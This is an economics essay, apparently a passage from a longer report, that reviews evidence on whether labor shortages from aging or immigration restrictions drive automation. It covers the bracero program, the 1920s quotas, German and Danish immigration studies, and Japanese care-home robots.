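The IFR usually measures robot density as the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The figures above are per 1,000 industrial workers, who also include miners and builders, so the two measures are not comparable. The 2025 densities in the table come from the IFR's November 2026 figures, as reported in Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*. The 2024 densities come from the IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*, and the installations from its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

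| Country | Density, 2024 | Density, 2025 | Robots installed in 2025 | Change in installations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 | 1,066 | 30,000 | −1% |
| Singapore | 818 | 873 | not given | not given |
| Germany | 449 | 469 | just under 25,000 | −8% |
| Japan | 446 | 452 | 36,219 | −19% |
| United States | 307 | 323 | about 38,500 | +12% |
| China | 166 | 193 | 354,000 | +20% |
| World | 132 | 152 | over 600,000 | +11% |

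The ranking broadly fits the aging account, with South Korea, Germany and Japan all near the top, but the figures need careful interpretation. South Korea's robot density fell by 13% in one year, even though its factories installed 30,000 robots that year. The drop seems more likely to reflect a change in how robots or employees were counted than a mass scrapping of machines, though the IFR gave no reason in its announcement.

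China's position has changed even more. In November 2024, IFR's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density* placed China above Germany, which then had 429 robots per 10,000 employees. The IFR has since adopted new Chinese employment data, and China now ranks 19th in the world. China had about 2 million robots in 2024, so a density of 166 implies around 120 million manufacturing employees, while a density above 429 would imply fewer than 47 million. Commentators who still describe China as more automated than Germany are relying on the old employment data. Even so, China's density rose by 147% between 2020 and 2025, and its factories installed 59% of the world's new robots last year.

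Aging is one of several possible reasons for that growth. According to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the IFR expects demographic change and labor shortages to keep driving Chinese demand, but its president, Jane Heffner, credits a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. Yearly purchases follow business conditions more than demography. Japan's workforce kept aging in 2025 while installations fell by almost a fifth, and the IFR thinks a major recovery is unlikely soon. It expects growth in South Korea in 2027 because of new investment by carmakers.

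### Does AI use rise with aging?

The robot estimates stop in 2014, before modern AI. More recent evidence suggests the scope for AI at work depends on income and skills. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to judge whether existing technology could feasibly take over a meaningful part of each of 18,797 work tasks in 124 economies. The share of automatable tasks ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China and rose strongly with income. AI was central to about 35% of the automatable tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70% in the richest.

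Income per person and internet use were the best predictors of a country's share, followed by schooling and the quality of government. These scores measure what is feasible rather than what people do, and a language model could make the same mistake in many countries. But adding the scores to a simpler forecast improved predictions of how many firms use AI in 19 of 23 countries. Countries with higher scores also devoted a larger share of their ChatGPT and Claude use to work, even after Garg and colleagues allowed for income, internet use and region.

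The country comparison did not include age structure, so it cannot show whether aging itself affects AI use. Simply comparing AI use with age would not settle the question, because older countries also tend to be richer, better educated and better connected.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory gives some reason to expect aging to have a weak effect on AI adoption. In their model, aging raises the pay of manual workers but lowers the pay of older people in office and support jobs, which makes software that does office work less attractive. Their finding on computers is consistent with this. But the model assumes that older people keep working. If they retire, accountants and administrators become scarce too, and employers would have more reason to replace them with AI.

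## Natural experiments: what firms do when migrant labor arrives or is cut off

Aging changes a country's workforce slowly, but immigration can change within a year and affect some places or industries much more than others. This makes the effect of immigration on firms easier to measure. Governments have sometimes shut out a whole group of foreign workers at once, and sometimes decided where a group of arrivals had to live. In both cases, economists can compare the firms, crops or regions most affected with the rest.

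### The end of the bracero program

From 1942 to 1964, the United States let employers hire Mexican workers, known as braceros, on temporary contracts. In the 1950s the program supplied almost half a million workers a year, nearly all to farms, usually for six weeks to six months. President John F. Kennedy thought it was clearly harming the pay and job prospects of American farm workers. In 1962 his administration raised the wage that farmers had to offer braceros, and the Johnson administration ended the program on the last day of 1964.

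The decision to end the bracero program rested on little evidence. A commission appointed by the labor secretary in 1959 had collected anecdotes and ignored the farm wage statistics the government already published. After the program ended, a Senate report attributed the rise in farm wages in California, Arizona and Texas between 1964 and 1965 to the departure of the braceros. But wages had risen by similar amounts in dozens of states that had lost no braceros.

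Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with other states, which the officials had not done. They used archival government counts of seasonal farm workers by state and month. In Arizona, Arkansas, California, New Mexico, South Dakota and Texas, braceros made up more than a fifth of these workers in 1955, and about a third on average. Other states employed few or none. If losing braceros raised pay, farm wages after 1964 should have risen faster in the six states than elsewhere. Instead, they rose more slowly than in states that had never had braceros, though the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Farms in the six states also hired no more American workers than the earlier trend would suggest. Local hiring rose briefly between 1964 and 1966, but it also rose in the states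 without braceros.

Clemens and colleagues worked out how large a wage increase to expect, using this approximation:

percentage rise in wages ≈ s × braceros' percentage share of farm workers

The value of s depends on what farms can change. If they keep the same equipment and crops, s is about 0.4, so wages would rise by about 12% in a state where braceros were 30% of the workforce. If they can buy more equipment of the kind they already use, s is about 0.1 and wages there would rise by about 3%. The wage data were inconsistent with both predictions.

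It seems unlikely that braceros who stayed on illegally produced this result. According to Mexican government records, 179,298 braceros left Mexico in 1964 and 179,535 returned. In the next few years the US Border Patrol caught barely more Mexicans than before, although its staff had grown slightly.

Growers instead changed how they farmed and what they planted. Their response depended on whether a machine was available, as the table shows. Output is for the states that lost many braceros, relative to other states.

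| Crop | Machinery when the program ended | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | Harvesters on sale since the late 1950s, but few in use | Rapid adoption in California; small, brief fall in output |
| Cotton | Machines already picked 78% of the main type | Faster mechanization in bracero states; small, brief fall in output |
| Sugar beets | About 40% of farms thinned and weeded by machine | Faster mechanization; larger and longer fall in output |
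| Lettuce, asparagus, strawberries, celery, pickling cucumbers | No comparable machine | Large and lasting fall in output |

Tomatoes are the clearest case of growers mechanizing after they lost migrant labor. The harvester roughly doubled the amount each worker could pick, yet few growers bought it while braceros were available. California's growers switched to it almost as soon as the bracero program ended. There was no comparable jump in adoption in Ohio, which had lost very few braceros. The evidence for the other machines is thinner, and the sugar beet data cover only one year after the program ended.

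This also helps to explain why wages did not rise. Suppose a district has 100 acres of tomatoes, and an acre takes one worker to pick by hand or half a worker by machine (the numbers are invented). With 80 workers, growers pick 60 acres by hand and 40 by machine. If 20 workers leave, growers can still harvest everything by picking 20 acres by hand and 80 by machine. Wages hardly move, because a grower who had to pay more would switch to the machine. They start to rise only after the district has lost 30 workers, when every acre is picked by machine. Where there is no machine, wages can rise sooner, but only until planting another crop becomes more profitable.

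### Inventions for the crops that lost workers

The tomato harvester already existed in 1964, so its spread shows only that scarce labor can speed up the adoption of a machine. In *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, San (2021) tested whether scarce labor also leads to new inventions, as the theory of directed technical change predicts. San compared 16 crops that had relied on foreign workers to different degrees, from 55% of seasonal labor in lettuce to 2% in tobacco. San used a computer search of patent texts to match 2,563 American harvesting and mowing patents from 1948 to 1985 to the first crop mentioned in each.

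After the bracero program ended, patents rose sharply for crops that had used many braceros and hardly changed for crops that had used few. Each extra percentage point of foreign labor before the closure led to about 3.3% more patents a year afterward. A difference of 16 points, a typical gap between crops, meant about 71% more patents, or nearly three extra a year on an average of four. The increase peaked three or four years after the program ended and lasted at least 15 to 20 years. San thinks patents rose so quickly because some inventions were already nearly ready, but that most of the later ones were new.

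The effect was concentrated in the work that used the most labor. Harvesting took about half of the labor hours on these crops, and an extra point of foreign labor raised harvesting patents by 3.1% in a version of the test that included more crops. Cultivating took about a quarter of the hours, and its patents rose by about 0.9%. Patents for working the soil, the least labor-intensive of the three, did not rise. This is what Acemoglu's theory predicts if harvesting machines mostly save labor.

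The bracero crops may have been on course to attract more inventions anyway, perhaps because they were behind in mechanization, but San found no sign of a difference in trend before 1965. The estimates were somewhat larger when San used each crop's average distance from Mexico and the share of people of Mexican origin in the counties that grew it as instruments.

Farm owners were still worse off. Farmland prices reflect the profits buyers expect, and they fell permanently in the counties that had depended most on braceros, relative to other counties in the bracero states. The new machines therefore did not make up for the lost labor. Together with the wage results, this suggests that the closure harmed landowners without noticeably helping the workers it was meant to protect. Others may have gained, such as shoppers who paid less for machine-harvested food, but San did not measure those gains.

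### Cities, farms and mines after the 1920s quotas

The bracero program covered little besides farming, but an earlier American restriction affected the whole economy. In the early 20th century, about a million European immigrants arrived each year. Congress introduced country quotas in 1921 and tightened them in 1924, and the limit for the affected countries eventually fell to 150,000 a year. The quotas hit Southern and Eastern Europe hardest and did not apply to Canada or Mexico.

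*The Effect of Immigration Restrictions on Local Labor Markets* (Abramitzky, Ager and colleagues, 2021) used this unevenness to compare 460 local labor markets. New immigrants tend to settle near people from their own country, so a town with many Italians lost far more arrivals than a town with just as many Germans.

In the cities, Americans from other parts of the country and immigrants from Mexico and Canada replaced the missing workers almost one for one. Manufacturers in the affected cities had no more horsepower per worker than those elsewhere, so there is no sign they turned to machines. Average factory wages rose by about 1% for every percentage-point fall in the foreign-born share of the population, but this estimate is only marginally significant. On a broader measure, income estimated from occupation and other characteristics, American-born workers in the affected areas did no better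 than those elsewhere.

Few replacements moved to the countryside. Farmers there planted less hay and corn, which needed a lot of labor, and more wheat, which was easier to farm with machines. The gasoline tractor had recently become commercially practical. The study has no direct data on tractor use over the whole period, so its main evidence of mechanization is the change in crops. Farm values did not fall, whereas they did after the bracero program ended.

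Mines simply shrank. Miners still did much of the drilling, blasting and loading by hand, and suitable machines were not available until the 1940s. States that lost many immigrants had fewer miners, and probably fewer mines. Investment per miner also fell.

The response therefore depended on whether employers could find other workers and, if not, whether they could buy a suitable machine. In the mines, the loss of migrants reduced output without speeding up automation, and the same could happen in any industry that lacks a suitable machine.

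### When workers arrive: Germany and Denmark

If losing workers encourages automation, gaining them should discourage it. The best evidence comes from Germany, where about 2.5 million ethnic Germans from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union settled between 1990 and 2006. They became citizens on arrival and could work immediately, but most ended up in low-skilled jobs. The few with higher qualifications often struggled to get them recognized.

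At first the newcomers chose where to live, and many chose regions with plenty of factory jobs. In 1996 or 1997, most West German states began assigning them to places by quotas based mainly on population, area and tax revenue. Anyone who moved away within three years lost welfare benefits. The number of newcomers a region received therefore no longer depended on local employers' need for workers.

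Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler (2024), in *Labor supply and automation innovation*, followed 127 West German regions from 1991 to 2006. They used software to separate automation patents, meaning those for devices that carry out a process independently, from other European patents. Automation made up about 27% of patents in the average region. When the low-skilled workforce grew by 10%, that share fell by 3.3 percentage points, equivalent to about 2.5 fewer automation patents a year. The number of other patents barely changed.

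Two further results support the idea that the newcomers made automation less urgent. First, the fall in inventions came from large manufacturers, and from inventions that change how a product is made rather than the product itself. These firms appear to have been inventing machines for their own factories and to have needed fewer of them once the newcomers arrived. Second, the fall occurred only where labor was already scarce.

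Wages explain little of the German result because regulation kept them from adjusting much, and the newcomers affected employment instead. A firm that cannot find workers may automate even when the machine costs more than labor. Suppose the agreed wage is 20 an hour and a machine costs 22 an hour, but nobody applies for the job. The firm may buy the machine anyway, since the alternative is to leave the work undone or raise everyone's pay. If migrants arrive who will work for 20, the firm hires them, which delays automation without changing the wage. Where employers can already find enough people at 20, more applicants do not affect automation.

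The effect peaked four years after the assignments began and then faded to about zero. This is puzzling, because the extra workers stayed. Perhaps the regions gradually absorbed them and the factories' need for workers returned. If so, admitting one group of migrants only postpones automation for several years.

Mann and Pozzoli, whose model the theory section described, studied actual robot purchases at about 3,000 Danish firms in 97 municipalities between 1995 and 2019. Over that period the share of non-Western migrants in the Danish workforce rose from about 1.5% to almost 8%. Between 1986 and 1998 the government had spread refugees around the country without regard to their skills or local economic conditions, and later arrivals often settled near people from their home country.

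Mann and Pozzoli used these settlement patterns to build an instrument. For a hypothetical municipality that was home to 10% of Denmark's Bosnians in 1993, they would predict 10% of later arrivals from Bosnia, however well its factories were doing. The prediction therefore depends on events abroad and on where earlier migrants lived, not on how many workers local firms want.

In Denmark, an increase of one percentage point in the migrant share reduced the probability that a firm adopted robots by 7%. Low-skill wages also fell where more migrants lived, and firms that paid higher wages tended to import more robots, so at least part of the effect seems to have come through wages.

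The 7% figure comes from a 2022 working paper. The journal version, *Robots and Immigration* (2024), also finds fewer robot adoptions where the share of non-Western immigrants was larger. It attributes this partly to the immigrants' age and skills, since many are in their prime working years and do work that robots can take over.

Robots were harder to measure than migrants. Denmark imports most of its robots, so Mann and Pozzoli used customs records, but they had to include a broad category of other machines to match industry totals. The records also missed robots that firms bought from Danish dealers. Mann and Pozzoli excluded small firms, for which the records were least reliable, and found similar results with a narrower definition of robots. A more basic problem is that the same places tend to attract migrants decade after decade, so the estimate may mix the effect of new arrivals with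 delayed effects of earlier ones.

Studies of American factories have found a similar pattern. The economist Ethan Lewis, one of the three who studied the braceros, found in 2011 that areas that received more low-skilled workers around the early 1990s were slower to adopt computer-controlled machine tools and other factory automation.

### A contrary result

Kirk Doran and Chungeun Yoon found the opposite for the United States in the early 20th century. The overall rate of invention rose when low-skilled immigrants arrived in large numbers. They also found that the immigration quotas of the 1920s reduced the number of patentable ideas.

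The findings conflict partly because the studies count different things. Doran and Yoon looked at inventions of all kinds, while Danzer and colleagues looked mainly at the share devoted to automation. Immigration could increase the total number of inventions while making labor-saving ones less attractive. But this does not fully explain the conflict, because in Germany the number of automation patents fell and the number of others barely changed, so the total must have fallen slightly too.

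San suggests another reason. Braceros came for a season and went home, so their departure mainly reduced the supply of labor. Immigrants who settle also buy goods, and some become inventors, both of which can encourage new technology. This probably matters for the 1920s, but it does not explain the German result, since the ethnic Germans also settled permanently.

The type of technology may matter most. In Acemoglu's theory, plentiful labor discourages only inventions that replace workers, and early 20th-century factories may have needed more inventions that make workers more useful. A safer conclusion is that low-skilled immigration slows the development of machines that do the migrants' jobs, but its effect on invention overall is uncertain.

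### Norwegian workers who faced robots and migrants together

All these studies treat robots and migrants as alternatives for the employer, but workers may face both at once. In *Intersecting Shocks*, Bennett and Johnsen (2025) studied Norwegian men without college degrees who were aged 18 to 49 in 2000. After the European Union expanded in 2004, many migrants from the new member states took jobs in Norway, especially in construction. Over the same period, manufacturers were installing robots.

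Bennett and Johnsen separated the two effects by using the fact that some occupations require a license that most of the migrants lacked. Two men in the same town could therefore face the same number of robots while only one faced competition from migrants. They measured exposure to robots by combining each area's mix of industries with robot use in five other European countries, so that it did not depend on how Norwegian firms were doing.

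Each additional robot per 1,000 workers reduced the earnings of local manufacturing workers by 3.2%. Construction workers lost about as much, although building sites use few robots. The losses fell on those whose tasks resembled factory work, probably because displaced factory workers competed for the same jobs.

Men who faced both robots and migrants lost 2.5 percentage points more of their earnings than men who faced robots alone. Men who faced only one had no significant loss. Most kept working, but in worse jobs. They were 18% more likely to move into service work such as sales or personal care, and tended to move to lower-paying employers. These changes account for about half of the loss. More also claimed disability insurance, but taxes and benefits replaced only a small part of the lost earnings.

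Migrants had taken some of the jobs that displaced factory workers would normally have moved into. Automation and immigration together can therefore put more pressure on a country's less-educated workers than either would alone. This supports Simon Johnson's worry about people already in low-paid jobs. The Norwegian results cover only men, though, and don't measure the benefits to people who gained from cheaper buildings or goods.

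Bennett and Johnsen also found no systematic link between changes in immigration and automation across Norwegian regions. This does not contradict the Danish result, because they measured robots using local industries and foreign robot use. A Norwegian firm that hired migrants instead of buying a robot could not have lowered that measure.

### The American cut-off of 2025 and 2026

The United States is going through another sharp drop in immigration. Economists at the Brookings Institution and the American Enterprise Institute estimate in *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows, 2025–2028* (2026) that more people left the country than arrived in 2025 and that the same will probably be true of 2026. Gooding (2026), in *How Historic US Population Decline, Fueled by Trump, Could Impact Americans*, reports the estimated net loss as 70,000 to 260,000 people in 2025 and 340,000 to 890,000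 in 2026. At the midpoint for 2026, the total population would shrink, which would be the first decline since 1790, according to The Straits Times' *US population poised for historic decline under Trump’s immigration crackdown* (2026).

The drop in U.S. net migration comes mainly from a fall in arrivals, from about 4.7 million in 2024 to 2.6 million in 2025, rather than from deportations. The Straits Times reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement is projected to remove 284,000 to 308,000 people in 2026. That is close to the 2024 total. *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows in 2025 and 2026* (Edelberg, Veuger and Watson, 2026), an earlier edition of the same research, puts that total at roughly 285,000.

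Even the size of the change is disputed. The CBO projection described earlier shows a net gain for 2025, partly because CBO assumed that stricter enforcement makes migrants less likely to leave voluntarily, perhaps for fear of not getting back in. Edelberg and colleagues assumed the opposite. The government's monthly household survey implies a net loss of at least 1.5 million, but that estimate of net migration is probably much too low. The survey's population totals were fixed in late 2024, so a drop in the number of immigrants automatically raises the estimated number of US-born people, which jumped by an implausible 2 million or more.

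There is good reason not to expect a repeat of 1965. Braceros lived in isolated camps and spent little of their pay in the United States, so farms lost workers but few customers. The immigrants missing today would have rented homes and bought food here as well as worked. Edelberg and colleagues estimate that immigrants' spending was $40 billion to $60 billion lower in 2025 than in 2024. A builder who loses buyers as well as workers has less reason to invest in a machine than one who loses only workers.

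Labor was also not scarce everywhere. In the second half of 2025, employers added about 14,500 jobs a month, fewer than the 20,000 to 50,000 needed to keep pace with labor force growth, and unemployment rose by 0.3 percentage points. The German evidence suggests that changes in labor supply affect automation mainly in tight labor markets, so the effect is likely to be limited to particular industries and places.

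Farms that hire through official schemes have probably lost fewer workers than you would expect from the overall immigration figures. The largest drop was among people whom border officials let in temporarily or with a notice to appear in immigration court, from 1.41 million in 2024 to about 70,000 in 2025. Temporary visas as a group, which include those for seasonal farm workers, fell by only about a tenth.

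Firms must also guess how long the restrictions will last. The bracero program ended for good, and the quotas of the 1920s lasted four decades. By contrast, Gooding reports that after the Republicans' defeat in the November 2026 midterm elections, President Trump conceded that his deportation policy may have been "too tough" and suggested a possible deal with the Democrats. A grower who expects workers to return in 2029 has little reason to buy a machine that will last 12 years.

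The earlier episodes suggest what to look for. Growers of hand-picked crops, such as strawberries and lettuce, would probably plant less before they mechanized, and new patents might follow within three or four years. Builders have few machines to turn to, so they are more likely to build less or pay more. There are some signs of businesses shrinking. Tara Watson of Brookings told Newsweek that surges in enforcement have eliminated jobs and forced small businesses to close where they occurred. This looks more like the 1920s, when mines cut back production, than the later mechanization of California's tomato farms.

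Economists could test this by comparing counties that had many recent arrivals in 2024 with similar counties that had few, before and after the change. But enforcement surges hit some cities much harder than others, and immigrants who fear the authorities are less willing to answer surveys. Both will make the effect of losing workers harder to separate from other disruption.

### From regions to countries, and from robots to AI

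These results don't safely extend to whole countries. Mann and Pozzoli measured the difference between municipalities, so their estimate leaves out anything that affected all of them equally. The migrant share of the Danish workforce rose by about 6.5 points, but it is unsafe to conclude, at 7% per point, that immigration reduced Danish robot adoption by roughly 40%.

Comparing regions could understate or overstate the national effect of migration on automation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a border closes and a company responds by developing a cheaper robot. Firms in the regions that lost migrants buy three extra robots per 1,000 workers, and firms elsewhere buy one extra because of the lower price. The comparison gives an effect of two because it misses the increase shared by all regions. A regional comparison would overstate the effect if a German manufacturer moved an automation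 project from a region with many newcomers to one with few. Patents would fall in the first region and rise in the second, so the study would record an effect even though the country had as many inventions as before.

Regions can also replace lost workers with people from elsewhere. American cities did this when they lost European immigrants in the 1920s, which is probably why their factories did not mechanize faster. Japan as a whole cannot solve a shrinking workforce by moving workers between cities, so the lack of a response in those factories is weak evidence about what would happen if every city lost workers at once. Shortages in aging countries also build up over decades, so firms can see them coming, whereas the bracero closure and the 1920s quotas cut off workers within a few years.

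The studies provide even less evidence about AI. Their data end in 2019 at the latest and cover people who picked crops, worked in factories or did other manual jobs, whereas a language model that writes reports competes with a different group of workers. Danzer and colleagues did count software as automation if it ran without human help, but the effect they found came mainly from manufacturers' production processes.

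A better test would use a sudden change in the supply of skilled office workers. The United States has used lotteries to allocate some of its H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreigners. Economists have already used these lotteries to study other effects on firms. Comparing the AI spending of firms that won and lost would show whether a shortage of foreign programmers leads firms to use more AI. This comparison would be fairer than most, but it would cover only the firms that applied.

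San infers from the bracero results that if AI replaces workers, labor becomes more plentiful or cheaper, which should weaken the incentive to develop more AI. This could hold back automation in jobs that displaced workers can take. It seems less likely to slow AI development overall, because AI companies sell the same models around the world and the supply of workers in any one country has little effect on their revenue.

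## Studies of care homes that use robots

Care is a hard test of the claim that machines can replace migrant workers, because no machine can do a care worker's job. California's tomato growers, by contrast, could buy a harvester that did the pickers' job when the braceros left. Japan has the best evidence because its prefectures (regional governments) began subsidizing robots for care homes in 2015.

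Japanese care homes struggle to find staff. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that care has about twice as many job offers per applicant as the Japanese average, and that the shortage of care workers could reach 570,000 by 2040. Care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, only 7% more than the average minimum wage, and homes have little room to raise pay because public insurance sets their fees. Homes can recruit from abroad, for which Japan opened a new visa route in 2019, or try to make each carer's work lighter.

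### What care robots do

Japan's economy ministry defines a robot as a device that senses information, makes a decision and acts on it physically. In care, the term covers many devices that don't look like robots, such as sensors in beds. The table shows how many nursing homes had each kind in 2017, and some homes had more than one.

| Device | What it does | Share of homes, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring sensors | Alert staff when a resident gets out of bed, falls or needs help | 14.9% |
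| Transfer aids | Help staff move a resident, for example from bed to wheelchair; some are worn by the carer, others are separate lifts | 7.7% |
| Mobility aids | Help residents walk, use the toilet or bathe | 5.3% |
| Communication robots | Talk to residents, entertain them or comfort them | 2.8% |
| Any of these or another care robot | | 26.0% |

Research on "robots" in Japanese care homes is largely about sensors. Sensors can spare carers some night-time checks, but someone still has to go to the resident when an alarm sounds.

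### What the subsidies changed

The Stanford health economist Karen Eggleston and her colleagues studied 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. The homes with robots were larger and more likely to have a personnel manager, and more of them were raising pay to keep staff. After allowing for such differences, the team found that homes with robots had 3% to 8% more staff. This does not show that the robots were the cause, because a well-run home may be better at both hiring people and buying equipment.

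The team therefore used the subsidies as an instrument. Prefectures typically paid half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000), and each decided in advance how many robots to support. The number planned averaged 0.21 per nursing home, ranging from zero in some prefectures to more than one in another. Prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labor markets and similar numbers of old people, which makes it more plausible that the differences in generosity were accidental.

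In the published estimates, a home in a prefecture with average plans was about 9 percentage points more likely to have a robot than a similar home in a prefecture with no plans, and it had about 2.5% more care workers. If the subsidies affected staffing only through robots, the 9 extra adopters in every 100 homes must account for the whole 2.5%. Dividing 2.5% by 0.09 gives 28% more care workers in a home that adopts robots. The same method gives 39% more nurses and about 26% more staff in total.

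These effects are very large. The average home had 42 care workers, so a purchase that might have been a few bed sensors would have added about 12 more. The division also magnifies any mistake. If generous prefectures had 2.5% more care workers for some unrelated reason, the method would count all of them as an effect of the robots. The team controlled for other subsidies, including those meant to help homes recruit, and for managers' views of the local labor shortage, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. They think the simple comparison understates the effect because homes that struggle to hire are more likely to buy robots. That is plausible, but this bias would have to explain a more than fivefold gap between the two estimates.

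*Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, a summary by Shorenstein APARC, the Stanford center that houses the research, describes a comparison of staffing trends. But the survey drew a new sample every year, so the team could compare homes only at a single point in time.

### More people, perhaps not more hours

The whole increase came from non-regular employees, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits. Adopting a robot roughly doubled the number of non-regular care workers, from an average of about 12. The number of regular employees did not clearly change.

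A home can employ more carers without providing more care. If it replaced six full-time carers with twelve half-time ones, for example, it would have six more employees but provide the same hours of care. The survey did not record hours, and Eggleston and colleagues accept that the effect on full-time-equivalent staffing may be neutral. Custodial homes were also about 97% full, their fees were fixed, and revenue did not grow noticeably faster in homes with robots, so they could hardly have paid for 28% more care. The most plausible interpretation is that robots, or the subsidies that came with them, changed who did the work and on what contracts much more than they changed the total amount of work.

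In the World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots*, the team wrote that robots modestly lowered nurses' monthly pay. They suggested that this was because sensors made night shifts lighter and more nurses moved to part-time work. Care workers' pay fell less, probably because it was already close to the legal minimum. The main results of the 2026 version of the study include no estimate for pay, so the effect remains uncertain.

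Robots also seem to have helped homes keep their staff. About a third of managers said retention was a problem, and adopting robots lowered the chance of a manager saying so by about 26 percentage points. The margin of error runs from about 2 to 50 points, and the fall in actual turnover was too small to distinguish from chance. Still, a lighter job is one of the few improvements that a home with fixed fees and a subsidy can offer its staff.

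In 2017, 21% of homes with robots had hired foreign workers, compared with 14% of other homes, and homes with robots were also more likely to plan to hire them. The same managers tend to try both, and Vogt and Koenig, who study robotic devices in Japanese care, likewise note that many facilities combine several responses to the labor shortage. When Eggleston and colleagues used the subsidies to isolate the effect of robots, the link with hiring foreigners disappeared. But their estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of 30 percentage points to a rise of 22, so we can't tell from it whether robots and migrants are substitutes in care. A robot that leads songs and exercises in Japanese might make it easier to employ carers who speak little of the language.

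### The surveys of 2020 and 2022

Three of the same researchers, Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Eggleston, ran their own surveys in 2020 and 2022 and published the results in 2025 as *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*. This time they could follow the same homes, though only 265 answered both surveys, according to I Advance Senior Care's *Using Robots in Nursing Homes Correlates with Higher Employee Retention*. They had no instrumental variable, so their results show only correlations.

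The effects on staffing are much smaller. The average home had 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with about 3% more caregivers, or 1.2 people, according to the researchers' brief for the Cato Institute. Non-regular staff again accounted for most of the gain. Fewer workers quit in homes that added robots. In the 2024 working paper, the number of full-time care workers fell by 3%, according to ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024). The two studies differ slightly, since one compares homes with and without robots and the other measures the effect of adding more. Even so, an increase of one caregiver is more plausible than an increase of twelve.

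The surveys also covered quality of care. Homes that adopted robots restrained residents less often, and in the working paper they had 26% fewer pressure ulcers, the sores that form when staff do not turn a bedridden person often enough. They also had 7% fewer falls at night. Monitoring robots had the strongest link with better care, which may be because their alerts bring a carer to the right bed sooner. Mobility robots were associated with more falls, perhaps because frail people used them to attempt more than they safely could.

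As robots took over more of the lifting, monitoring and similar tasks, staff moved toward what the researchers call "human touch" work. If that is right, the homes used much of the time saved for residents rather than to manage with fewer staff.

### A home that sent its robots back

For *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright spent time with the engineers running a large government care-robot project and then seven months in a care home near Tokyo that he calls Sakura. The home tried three robots in six-week trials: Hug, a lifting machine; Paro, a furry robot seal that responded to touch; and Pepper, a humanoid that helped with recreation.

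Hug, the lifting robot, looked the most useful of the three. Staff at Sakura together lifted residents about 400 times a day, and more than 80% of the care workers reported back pain. Yet Wright told Jason Danely in *Relatives and Robots* that they rejected Hug perhaps more firmly than the other two robots. They wanted to care for residents with their own hands, and one said that the machine moved people "like a piece of luggage". Some residents were happy with the robots, particularly Paro.

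Staff also had to clean, store, update and move the robots, which took time from the conversation and relationships that Wright regards as the skilled part of the job. The director concluded that none of the three had saved enough labor, and the home did not adopt them. The staff were open to other technology. They kept their records on iPads, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job nobody wanted to do.

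Wright blames the way engineers divide care into separate physical tasks, which makes care look easier to automate than it is. The engineers he observed had little contact with the people who would use their machines.

### Do the findings conflict?

Wright's research and the surveys mostly measure different things. Wright studied a lifting machine and two communication robots, while the gains in the surveys came mainly from monitoring sensors. In 2017 only about 3% of homes had a floor-standing lifting device, and only about 3% had communication robots. A sensor under a mattress needs little attention and does not come between a carer and a resident.

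The larger headcounts do not contradict Wright either. Robots could raise headcounts by creating extra work or by making the job more attractive, which would make recruiting easier. But the survey evidence also shows that fewer people quit and fewer residents had sores. This counts against the extra-work explanation, because neither result is likely in a home where machines were wearing out the staff.

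Selection probably explains some of the remaining difference. A home that tries a robot for six weeks and returns it appears in a later survey as a home without robots, so the surveys compare homes that were satisfied enough to keep their robots with a group that includes dissatisfied homes. Sakura shows what can happen in a dissatisfied home, but one case cannot show how many such homes there are.

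Managers seem to see larger benefits from monitoring robots than workers do, although the surveys' questions were not identical. When Eggleston's team surveyed more than 700 managers in 2020, 72% agreed that the robots relieve workers' mental stress. In a government survey of workers who had used such robots, 42% said the robots reduced psychological burden, and 32% said they visited residents' rooms less often.

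Nearly 88% of the managers thought that non-wearable lifts reduced physical strain, but the carers at Sakura did not want one, even though they had sore backs. Both groups may be right, because a lift can spare a carer's back only if the carer is willing to use it. Training and a longer trial might have changed some minds at Sakura, but practice would not obviously remove the objection that a machine is disrespectful.

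### From minutes saved to posts

To estimate how many migrants care robots could replace, a country needs to know how many hours of work the robots save, but good figures are scarce. Eggleston and colleagues note that few studies have documented technology consistently reducing the workload of support staff, and their own research does not measure this effect.

Some uses of robots clearly save no labor. Taipei Times (2026) describes a visit to a Japanese facility where Pepper, a robot its maker has discontinued, led an exercise class while a human handler did the same movements beside it. A home needs one member of staff for such a class with or without the robot.

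Bed sensors are more promising. Suppose a hypothetical home fills 20 eight-hour care shifts every day, and sensors save 20 minutes of checking per shift, but false alarms, charging and repairs take up 5 minutes. The net saving would be 15 minutes a shift, or 1,825 hours a year. A full-time carer works about 1,800 hours a year, so the sensors would save about one of the 32 or so posts needed to fill all the shifts, or 3%.

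However, the home may not be able to cut that post, because the 15 minutes are scattered over 20 shifts and a floor with one carer at night still needs that carer. To cut a post, a home would have to redraw the schedule, for example by having one person watch the alarms on two floors. The legal staffing minimum is less of an obstacle. Japan requires one carer or nurse for every three residents, and the average custodial home has one for every 1.2, though that figure counts part-time staff as whole people.

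A 3% saving would be useful but small across Japan. Vogt and Koenig report that the country needed 1.49 million long-term caregivers in 2012, and that planners expected this number to grow by a million by 2025. Saving 3% of about 2.5 million posts would free 75,000, compared with a projected shortage of 570,000 in 2040. To close that gap, robots would have to save a net of nearly two hours on every eight-hour shift. This estimate is rough because the two figures are for different years and many carers work in private homes, where the devices are less common. Still, it suggests that sensors alone will not remove the need for more workers, whether from Japan or abroad.

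A 3% time saving could still matter to a home that is one carer short. If a few tired carers also stay because of the sensors, that may matter more than the time saved, because the home would have fewer replacements to recruit.

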